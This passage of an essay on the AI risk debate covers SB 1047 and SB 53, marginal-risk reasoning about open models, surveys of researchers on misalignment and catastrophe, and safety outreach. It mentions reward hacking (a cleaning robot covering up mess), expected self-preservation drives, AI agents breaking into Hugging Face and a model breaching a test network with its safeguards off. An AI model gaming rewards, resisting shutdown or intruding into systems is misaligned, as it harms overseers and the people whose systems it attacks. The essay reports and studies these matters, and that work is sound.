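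Supporters of the bill took this fact as the reason for it. In *Yoshua Bengio*, his reply to Li in Fortune, Bengio (2024) cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images. Its terms of use forbade this, but nobody could withdraw the model. He accepted that complying with the bill would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. Both sides so expected the bill to discourage developers from releasing some models. Ng saw this as a drawback, while Bengio thought it was right if the models were dangerous enough, and wanted a democratic process to decide how dangerous is too dangerous.

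Both articles came from interested parties. Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's, and Li had founded a start-up, World Labs, that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The text of the bill is a better guide to its requirements than either article.

### Marginal risk

The 25 authors of the paper on open foundation models, who included Narayanan, proposed six steps for judging an open model's marginal risk compared with closed models, search engines or older software:

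1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse, covering dangers from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six were incomplete because they had not shown an increase in risk. The researchers stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, and it does not show that there was no increase.

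They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for hacking, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to find software flaws, hackers already had automated tools for doing so, and defenders could use AI to find and fix the same flaws first. They considered the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open models had made such images much easier to produce, amateurs could run the models on a phone, and the images had already harmed people.

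SB 1047 had its own marginal-risk test, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A skeptic who thought chatbots merely repeated what was on the internet could have accepted that exclusion as protection. But it covered only information, not attacks that a model carried out itself.

The figures below are invented. They show how someone can believe that misuse is real and still reject a ban on publishing a model. All are yearly averages in millions of dollars.

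| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from cyberattacks before the model exists | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra damage by attackers who use the model | 100 | 400 |
| Damage that defenders prevent by using it | 60 | 60 |
| Net extra damage, or marginal risk | 40 | 340 |
| Other benefits of publishing the model | 90 | 90 |
| Result of banning publication | 50 worse | 250 better |

Criminals do $100 million of extra damage with the weaker model, so misuse is real. But a ban would leave society worse off, because it would prevent $40 million of net damage and give up $90 million of benefits. Once attackers' extra damage passes $150 million, a ban would leave society better off. Someone who opposes banning the weaker model should therefore support a ban above that threshold, unless the benefits or the defences have also grown.

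Averages like these can also hide rare disasters. If publishing the model created a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack costing $500 billion, that alone would add $500 million to the average and outweigh everything else. SB 1047 was about disasters of this kind, and there is hardly any evidence for estimating how likely they are. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't account for dangers nobody yet understands and isn't enough on its own to decide whether to publish a model.

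The bill was also milder than a ban. A developer could have published a model that passed its tests, though with some legal risk. A skeptic who rejects the bill based on the figures for the weaker model must also argue that fear of liability would have stopped developers from publishing harmless models. Li and Ng did argue this, but their prediction could not be tested because the bill was vetoed.

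### The cyber results of 2026

The judgement that cyber risk was low depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By late 2026 the last assumption was in serious doubt. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested whether they could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.

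This is strong evidence against LeCun's view that such abilities were remote, which was why he dismissed the bill's supporters in 2024. It is less direct evidence about open-weight models, because OpenAI has kept the tested models' weights private and normally runs them with safeguards. But a test without safeguards resembles what an attacker could do with an equally capable open model. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest advances, and that its simulated networks lacked the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

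The reasoning about marginal risk still works, but the evidence has changed, and anyone who used it in 2024 to dismiss cyber misuse needs to reassess the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan have partly done so, and now find it plausible that attackers will gain the advantage. They still prefer stronger defences, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results in a similar way, by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. A short gap between closed and open models supports both camps, because restricting publication in one place might delay attackers by only months, but defenders could use those months to repair their systems.

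### SB 53 and the skeptics

After the veto, Newsom proposed a group of researchers, led by Li, to suggest new guardrails. In its report, the group recommended targeted transparency and whistleblower protections, which shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

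Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a full safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and fines are capped at $1 million. Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it a lighter touch that lets companies fill in the requirements as they establish best practices.

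Li came closest to accepting it, because her group's recommendations went into the law. Their inclusion suggests that her 2024 article was an objection to the remedy, but it does not show that she personally endorses every clause, or what she thinks about loss of control.

*California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, an unsigned article in Ng's newsletter, The Batch, reluctantly welcomed SB 53 and three other new California laws as better than SB 1047, but criticized some for still putting burdens on models instead of regulating applications. It objected even to disclosure requirements on those grounds. After the 2024 veto, Ng himself had called for more transparency about AI models, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about whether the law should require it.

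LeCun welcomed transparency requirements in his 2023 Senate testimony, which suggests that SB 53 would trouble him less than SB 1047 did, though he may see the law differently.

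## What surveys say about the risks AI researchers accept

LeCun, Ng and the other well-known skeptics are a few people in a large field, so their views may not be typical. In surveys, AI researchers mostly share the skeptics' priorities and more often name misuse or disinformation as a worry than extinction. But in the best-known survey that asked for a probability, the median answer for extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, which few people would call negligible.

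### The newest results

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems), Sandle reported on 7 November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). LeCun had argued against a slowdown less than a month earlier in Seoul, so he appears to be in the minority on this question. But researchers who support a slowdown might do so for different reasons, such as lost jobs or extinction, and their support alone doesn't show which.

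In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The petition warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow AI's advance. Only people who agree with a petition sign it, so the signatures can't show how common the view is.

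*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe, in per cent.

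| Risk | If current practices continue | If organisations and governments take cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0 | 11 |
| Misalignment | about 17 | 9 |
| Competition between developers | 16.6 | 7 |
| False information | 12.8 | 5 to 10 |

These specialists considered misalignment about as dangerous as the risks that skeptics accept. The 95 per cent confidence interval for power centralisation (12.1 to 24.8) contains every other figure in its column, so the order of the rows means little. The top row, "dangerous capabilities", covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether a criminal or a misaligned system uses them, so someone who fears only criminals could also give it a high score.

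None of these figures is a probability of extinction. A million deaths is far fewer than the 80 million Marcus requires for a catastrophe, and a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

The participants were also unusual, in that they had to have worked or published on AI risk or governance, and they rated only the risks they knew about. People who study misalignment probably chose the subject because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and report that the volunteers disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. An average of 17 per cent could come from a group in which half say 2 per cent and half say 32 per cent.

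When all the specialists surveyed chose their top three concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 per cent, followed by power centralisation with 24 per cent and disinformation with 22 per cent.

### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much broader group. The University College London (UCL) team emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. It published its first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

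The researchers asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories:

- malicious use: 10.6 per cent
- incorrect or inappropriate use: 9.9 per cent
- misinformation: 8.8 per cent
- lost jobs: 7.1 per cent
- bias: 4.5 per cent
- alignment and control: 4.0 per cent
- power concentration: 3.9 per cent
- existential risk: 3.4 per cent

One respondent worried about how people use much less intelligent AI for their own benefit, rather than about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself." Gebru or Bender might have said the same, but few respondents shared the skeptics' particular concerns. Hardly more respondents worried about control by a few companies, LeCun's greatest fear, than about existential risk.

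Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers in the summary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey "suggests not". That overstates the result, because respondents could name only their greatest worry. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent might still have written about jobs. Almost 90 per cent of respondents didn't mention malicious use either, but that doesn't show they think it harmless.

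The fear of losing control is also spread across several categories. Besides existential risk and alignment, these include advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). The five categories add up to 12 per cent, although the true share is probably lower because one answer could count in up to three categories. Existential risk is far from being most researchers' main concern, but the 3.4 per cent figure understates the wider worry about control.

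Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 per cent saw them as equal and 9 per cent saw more risks. People who are optimistic about AI may still think its risks are large. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41 per cent expected both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

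Most of the UCL respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, as LeCun and Ng do. But two-thirds thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' effects, which is hard to reconcile with Ng's argument that the law should regulate applications. The question didn't mention legal liability, so the answers don't show how many respondents would have supported SB 1047.

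About half of the respondents thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Accepting something like the standard argument's claim about capability therefore goes with more concern about its conclusion, but about 95 per cent of those who accepted the claim still named something else, as LeCun would have.

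### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 per cent responded. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

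Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. For five of the statements, the table shows the share of all respondents who agreed and each group's average rating.

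| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
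| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The 77 per cent and the 43 per cent add up to 120, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20 per cent agreed with both. These views are compatible, because someone can think the public debate exaggerates a danger that researchers should still work on. By the same arithmetic, at least 14 per cent wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe while expecting future AIs to be tools without goals. Presumably they expected people or accidents to cause the catastrophe.

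The statement didn't specify what would cause the catastrophe, so the 77 per cent doesn't measure support for the standard argument. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another considered it a misconception that catastrophe would come from rogue AI, and expected it to come from harms that build up slowly, such as fake news and inequality.

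The groups differed by less than half a point on the statement about self-preservation, which comes closer to instrumental convergence, but by about a point and a half on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. This suggests that many researchers outside AI safety doubt the claim about failed oversight more than the claim that advanced systems will seek to preserve themselves. The comparison is fragile, though, because every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

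Field also asked respondents how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", and the paper gives conflicting figures. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it. But a table shows that 63 per cent had either never heard of it or knew nothing about it beyond the name, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it. The 21 per cent is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well.

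People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some skepticism better than disagreement does. The correlation is weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. It could also arise because worry leads people to read about AI safety. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which means many must have accepted something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

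### Field's reading experiment

Partway through the survey, respondents read one of four texts, assigned at random:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises fears about alignment
- part of Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that concentrates on other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as a baseline because it doesn't discuss AGI or extinction

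They then rated the nine statements again. Concern about catastrophe rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The texts had similar effects, though readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Some objected that the text they read merely extended past trends into the future, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Comparing the final ratings of two groups that small would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Field instead compared each person's answers before and after reading, which is more sensitive but could still easily miss a modest effect. The result is evidence against large, sudden changes of mind after a few minutes' reading, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a longer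 conversation.

The WIRED article was about misuse, which most skeptics already accept as a danger. But Field used it only for comparison, and didn't ask anyone to consider whether a reason to fear misuse might also be a reason to fear misalignment.

### Concern and probability in 2023

In an older survey, run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues rated how much concern various scenarios deserved. AI Impacts released the results in 2024, and they later appeared in a journal as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). According to DailyAI, deepfakes concerned 86 per cent of respondents, and manipulation of public opinion and engineered weapons each concerned more than 70 per cent. More than half thought authoritarian control deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with wrongly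 set goals ranked below all of these.

Yet between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Many researchers who were more concerned about deepfakes must therefore have considered extinction a serious possibility too. The UCL survey could not have shown this, because respondents were asked for only one worry.

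"Similarly bad" included the permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, so a respondent could give a high figure while expecting nearly everyone to survive.

On the question about AI advances in general, the median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. The median better describes a typical respondent, but it does not show how widely the answers varied.

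### How wording and sampling change the answers

In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers about the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and others about the chance that this would happen because people failed to control AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. But *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of 5 per cent for the general question and 10 per cent for the narrower one. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual's answers were necessarily inconsistent. Chance could explain the difference, or naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

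Wording affected forecasts of AI progress much more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in the 2023 survey, the median date moved by more than 69 years when the question was about full automation of labour rather than machines that could do most human work as well as people.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities. They think doing so treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction-like outcomes in four ways in 2023, and that the median was 5 per cent for three and 10 per cent for the other. This is a good answer to the charge that one badly worded question produced the result, but it doesn't show that respondents had a sound basis for their numbers.

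Better wording also can't recover the views of people who never reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because of its framing. Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's co-authors, ignored her invitation and suspected that junior researchers with less email were more likely to answer. If 30 per cent of a field feared extinction and those people were twice as likely as their colleagues to respond, a survey would show 46 per cent. About nine in ten of the people whom Field and the UCL team contacted didn't answer, so a bias of this size is possible in either direction.

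*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. The wording had changed slightly and AI had advanced since the original survey, but people who choose to attend such an event are plainly not typical researchers.

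Most of the surveys are also out of date. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the likelihood of losing control, but broadly agreed that AI at the time lacked the abilities to cause it. Survey respondents who relied on that second judgement might have answered differently after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

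### Accepting two risks and moving between them

A survey may show that people accept both misuse and misalignment as dangers, but not how they came to do so. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers accept misuse, 40 accept misalignment, and all 40 are among the 80. The totals would be the same whether the 40 started with misuse and reasoned their way to misalignment, started with misalignment, or worry about new technology in general.

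Finding out would require following the same researchers as their views change, or randomizing which risk they discuss first and checking whether the order matters. Saeri and colleagues questioned the same experts three times, but within three months and to refine the experts' estimates of each risk. Hoes and Gilardi randomized which risk people read about, but their participants were members of the public. Interviews with researchers and long discussions between forecasters who disagree can follow a person's reasoning more closely, but they involve far fewer people.

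## Outreach that began from risks both sides accepted

Since 2015, people who fear advanced AI have tried to reach researchers who don't by writing statements that skeptics could sign, presenting safety as an ordinary engineering problem, interviewing researchers one at a time, and bringing opposing forecasters together. A researcher may respond by signing a statement, working with people on the other side, or coming to think that loss of control is more likely. Signatures are the easiest to count, but people can sign a statement, or even write a paper together, without changing what they believe.

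### The letter of January 2015

On 2 January 2015 about 70 researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a three-day conference on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited no journalists because it wanted people to speak candidly, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Soon afterwards FLI published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter called for research on gaining AI's benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls", and did not mention extinction. Its main demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

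Stuart Russell is listed first among the signatories, who include LeCun, Hinton and Bengio. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, and Grady Booch of IBM also signed, and both argued publicly against fear of superintelligence in 2016. FLI does not name Ng, Marcus, Gebru, Bender, Narayanan or Melanie Mitchell among the prominent signatories, though the full list has more than 11,000 people.

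LeCun could sign the letter without accepting anything new. Some people signed it to calm fears about superintelligence, while others wanted to act on those fears. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who helped write the letter, told Popular Science that its purpose was to calm the hysteria about superintelligence and raise nearer-term problems. An AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us", he said. But the research document published with the letter had a section on superintelligence. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for FLI to distribute in research grants, and said that civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. Popular Science, which had praised the letter for its calm, added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

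The letter included some common ground on misalignment. Selman thought it reasonable to study how a system might achieve a high-level goal in a way nobody anticipated, which is a mild form of the standard argument's claim about unintended goals. LeCun accepted much the same point in his 2019 exchange with Russell. The letter left out instrumental convergence and failed oversight, on which the signatories would have disagreed.

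LeCun and Bengio both signed the letter. Soon after it appeared, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) presented them as unworried about superintelligence. Eight years later Bengio was warning of extinction and LeCun was not, a difference that their signatures cannot explain.

In *The AI Wars* (2015), Conn wrote on FLI's website that few AI researchers had worried about safety when the year began, "but that all changed quickly". This is weak evidence, because FLI had organised much of the activity Conn was describing. Conn's later observations also count against the claim. In *Transcript* (2016), an interview about AI safety, Conn recalled watching four White House symposia that summer and noticing how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

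LeCun stayed in contact with the people who were worried. He attended a private FLI meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). Two years later, he co-wrote the article arguing that intelligent machines would not want to dominate.

### The letter on autonomous weapons

In July 2015 FLI published another letter, the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, at a major AI conference. It called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding. The signatories listed in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* include LeCun, Etzioni and Hinton.

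The letter is about the people who would own the weapons, although its phrase about human control may suggest a fear of rogue machines. The signatories warn that the weapons would need no rare materials, would become as common as Kalashnikovs, and would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. In the terms used here, the danger they feared is misuse, because a drone that killed exactly the people a dictator wanted dead would be working properly.

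LeCun conceded more by signing this letter than the January one, because this one asked governments for a ban. His signature is consistent with his later opposition to SB 1047, since the ban would apply to one use of AI and not to general research. The letter also warned that AI weapons could cause a public backlash against the whole field, which gave researchers a professional reason to sign even if they thought the idea of extinction was absurd.

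Fewer researchers signed than the total number of signatures suggests. At one count, Future of Life Institute (2015) had 20,171 signatures, of which 2,981, about one in seven, came from researchers in AI and robotics.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people who worked in AI signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. LeCun had not signed when the statement appeared.

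The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. Sam Altman had criticised FLI's pause letter, published two months earlier, for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that with a longer statement "people might object to small details". Hendrycks told Roose that they kept it short to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or how to prevent them. He also said that many researchers had expressed their concerns only in private, and he wanted others to know how many there were.

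The sentence doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Extinction "from AI" could mean that a system escapes human control, that terrorists use a model to design a disease, or that a military program starts a nuclear war by mistake. A researcher who completely rejected the standard argument could sign because of misuse alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will kill everyone by default, could sign too. He told Fast Company (*What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*) that the wording also suited people who thought the problem was more or less under control, and called it "a tent large enough to include me."

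This openness gained signatures but hid what the signatories believed. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but two days after publication he wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought set a low bar, and had overlooked the word "extinction". He resolved not to sign group statements again, though he signed Mozilla's five months later. Anyone counting signatures would have included him among the people who feared extinction, though his is only one case.

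The organisers described the agreement more narrowly than the wording of the sentence people signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* called the signatories a "historic coalition" that had established the importance of extinction risk from "advanced, future AI systems". The signed sentence contains neither "advanced" nor "future", and it would also cover a criminal using an existing system.

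Some skeptics took the statement on extinction risk from AI to be about loss of control, the cause they doubted most, although its wording was meant to leave the cause open. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the phrase "risks from AI" was ambiguous and implied an autonomous rogue agent. They thought a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much earlier. They might have preferred a statement that mentioned misuse explicitly, although they also objected to treating extinction as more urgent than harms already under way.

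Lazar and colleagues accepted that the rapid progress of 2023 had perhaps raised the chance of a rogue system wiping out humanity. But they argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors could do this, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger depended instead on a scientific advance that nobody could predict, they thought more urgent risks should come first.

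That argument leaves out a danger that is some years away but takes years to prepare for. It does raise a fair question about the company leaders, who signed a warning about products they kept building. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company that she would believe the warnings weren't theatre when the signatories "quit their jobs, unplug the data centers". The data centres are still running, though Jacob Coxon quit his job in September 2026.

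There is little sign that the 2023 statement changed skeptics' minds. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is listed among the early signatories of the 2015 letter in AI Magazine's printing of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He responded to the 2023 statement that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, the unreliability of information and the exploitation of natural resources. Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, who work at Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, also argued against the focus on extinction, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The best evidence that the statement had an effect is Ng's letter *Existential Risk?*, because it prompted the conversations that left him more hostile to the cause.

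### Safety as the prevention of accidents

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to interest their colleagues in AI safety without mentioning extinction. One of them, Chris Olah, complained in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) that most discussion of the subject had been "very hypothetical and speculative". He wanted to base it on real machine learning research instead.

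Their paper is about accidents, by which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, mean harm that nobody intended and that results from a badly designed system. They describe five problems and illustrate them with a cleaning robot:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
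- **Scalable oversight.** Its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback which objects are rubbish.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with new ways of mopping, but must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean offices, and some of its habits are dangerous in a factory.

People who don't believe in superintelligence can still want a robot that doesn't knock over vases. The "accidents" in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" include what other people call misalignment, because the first two problems, negative side effects and reward hacking, arise when designers specify the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues presented the standard argument's claim about unintended goals, and part of its claim about failed oversight, as ordinary faults that an engineer would want to fix. They didn't ask readers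 to accept that such systems would seek power or that humans might go extinct.

*Concrete Problems* is the clearest attempt to start from a risk that skeptics accept and move towards misalignment, but evidence about whether it persuaded anyone is also the hardest to find. Thousands of later papers cite it, but a researcher can cite it in work on robot safety without having any opinion about extinction. A limited search found no study that asked researchers whether the paper had brought them into the field.

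*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) continued the approach. It introduces safety through machine learning systems in hospitals, on roads and in military command centres, and lists alignment as one of four research problems, alongside robustness, monitoring and the safety of the systems in which people deploy AI. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, so the paper shows that they still thought the approach worthwhile but is weaker evidence that they had persuaded anyone else.

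Field asked survey respondents whether they knew the term "scalable oversight", which indirectly tests the paper's reach. Nine years after the paper appeared, 58 per cent knew no more than the name, compared with 63 per cent for "instrumental convergence", a term from philosophy. Among academics the figures were 63 and 70 per cent. The engineering term was therefore only slightly better known, at least in this small sample. Field didn't ask about reward hacking, which might have been better known.

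Even if the paper drew many people into safety research, they may not have changed their minds about loss of control. Someone can work on reward hacking for years and still consider it a manageable fault, which is how LeCun sees badly chosen objectives. But that person will have seen systems pursue the wrong goal, which could matter if the faults become more serious.

### Interviews with about 100 researchers

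Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, spoke directly with 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Most had submitted papers to leading machine learning conferences. Shermohammed and Gates (2023) analysed the results in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers*.

Gates began by asking what excited and worried the researchers about AI, which gave them a chance to raise the risks they already accepted. The conversation then moved to how capable AI might become, and Gates presented two of the standard argument's claims: that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on both. A common objection was that people would test a system before relying on it, much as LeCun expects.

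Five or six months later, 51 per cent of the researchers who answered a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new in their work. These results are much more encouraging for outreach than those of Field's experiment, in which reading a text for a few minutes made no clear difference. The follow-up took place before ChatGPT was released, so the release can't explain the answers.

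But the researchers were judging their own change of mind and reporting it to the person who had tried to interest them in the subject. A "lasting effect" might also mean that they better understood a view they still rejected. There was no comparison group that discussed something else, and the people who agreed to an interview may have been unusually open to the subject. Gates also opened every interview the same way, so the results can't show whether starting from researchers' own worries made them more receptive to the arguments that followed.

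*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports a smaller follow-up in which 28 machine learning researchers read introductory texts on AI safety and rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. Their favourite was a series of posts by Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, about how AI systems can change in kind as they grow. Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* came near the middle, and a long philosophical report by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power came last. According to Field's summary, the researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical texts that were aimed at machine learning researchers and usually written by them.

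This supports the approach of *Concrete Problems*, though a text can also win agreement by claiming less. Carlsmith argued that AI may permanently disempower humanity, which is much harder to agree with than the observation that larger models behave in surprising ways. Gates and Burns measured what researchers thought of the texts, not how much the texts changed their views. With 28 readers, small differences in rank also mean little.

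### Forecasters who disagreed

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. In 2023 researchers there recruited 22 people, half concerned about AI and half skeptical, and had them spend eight weeks reading background material, discussing their reasons and looking for the questions on which their disagreement depended.

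Most of the 22 were not AI researchers. The skeptics were mainly superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events in general, and the concerned participants were specialists in AI risk. The study is therefore better evidence about whether careful people can resolve this dispute than about how a machine learning professor would respond.

The table gives each group's median forecast.

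| Forecast | Concerned | Skeptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% | 250 |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Eight weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, and the skeptics' rose by about a fifth, but theirs started so low that the increase was only 0.02 percentage points. The groups probably didn't disagree because they were unfamiliar with each other's arguments, since both had spent weeks studying them.

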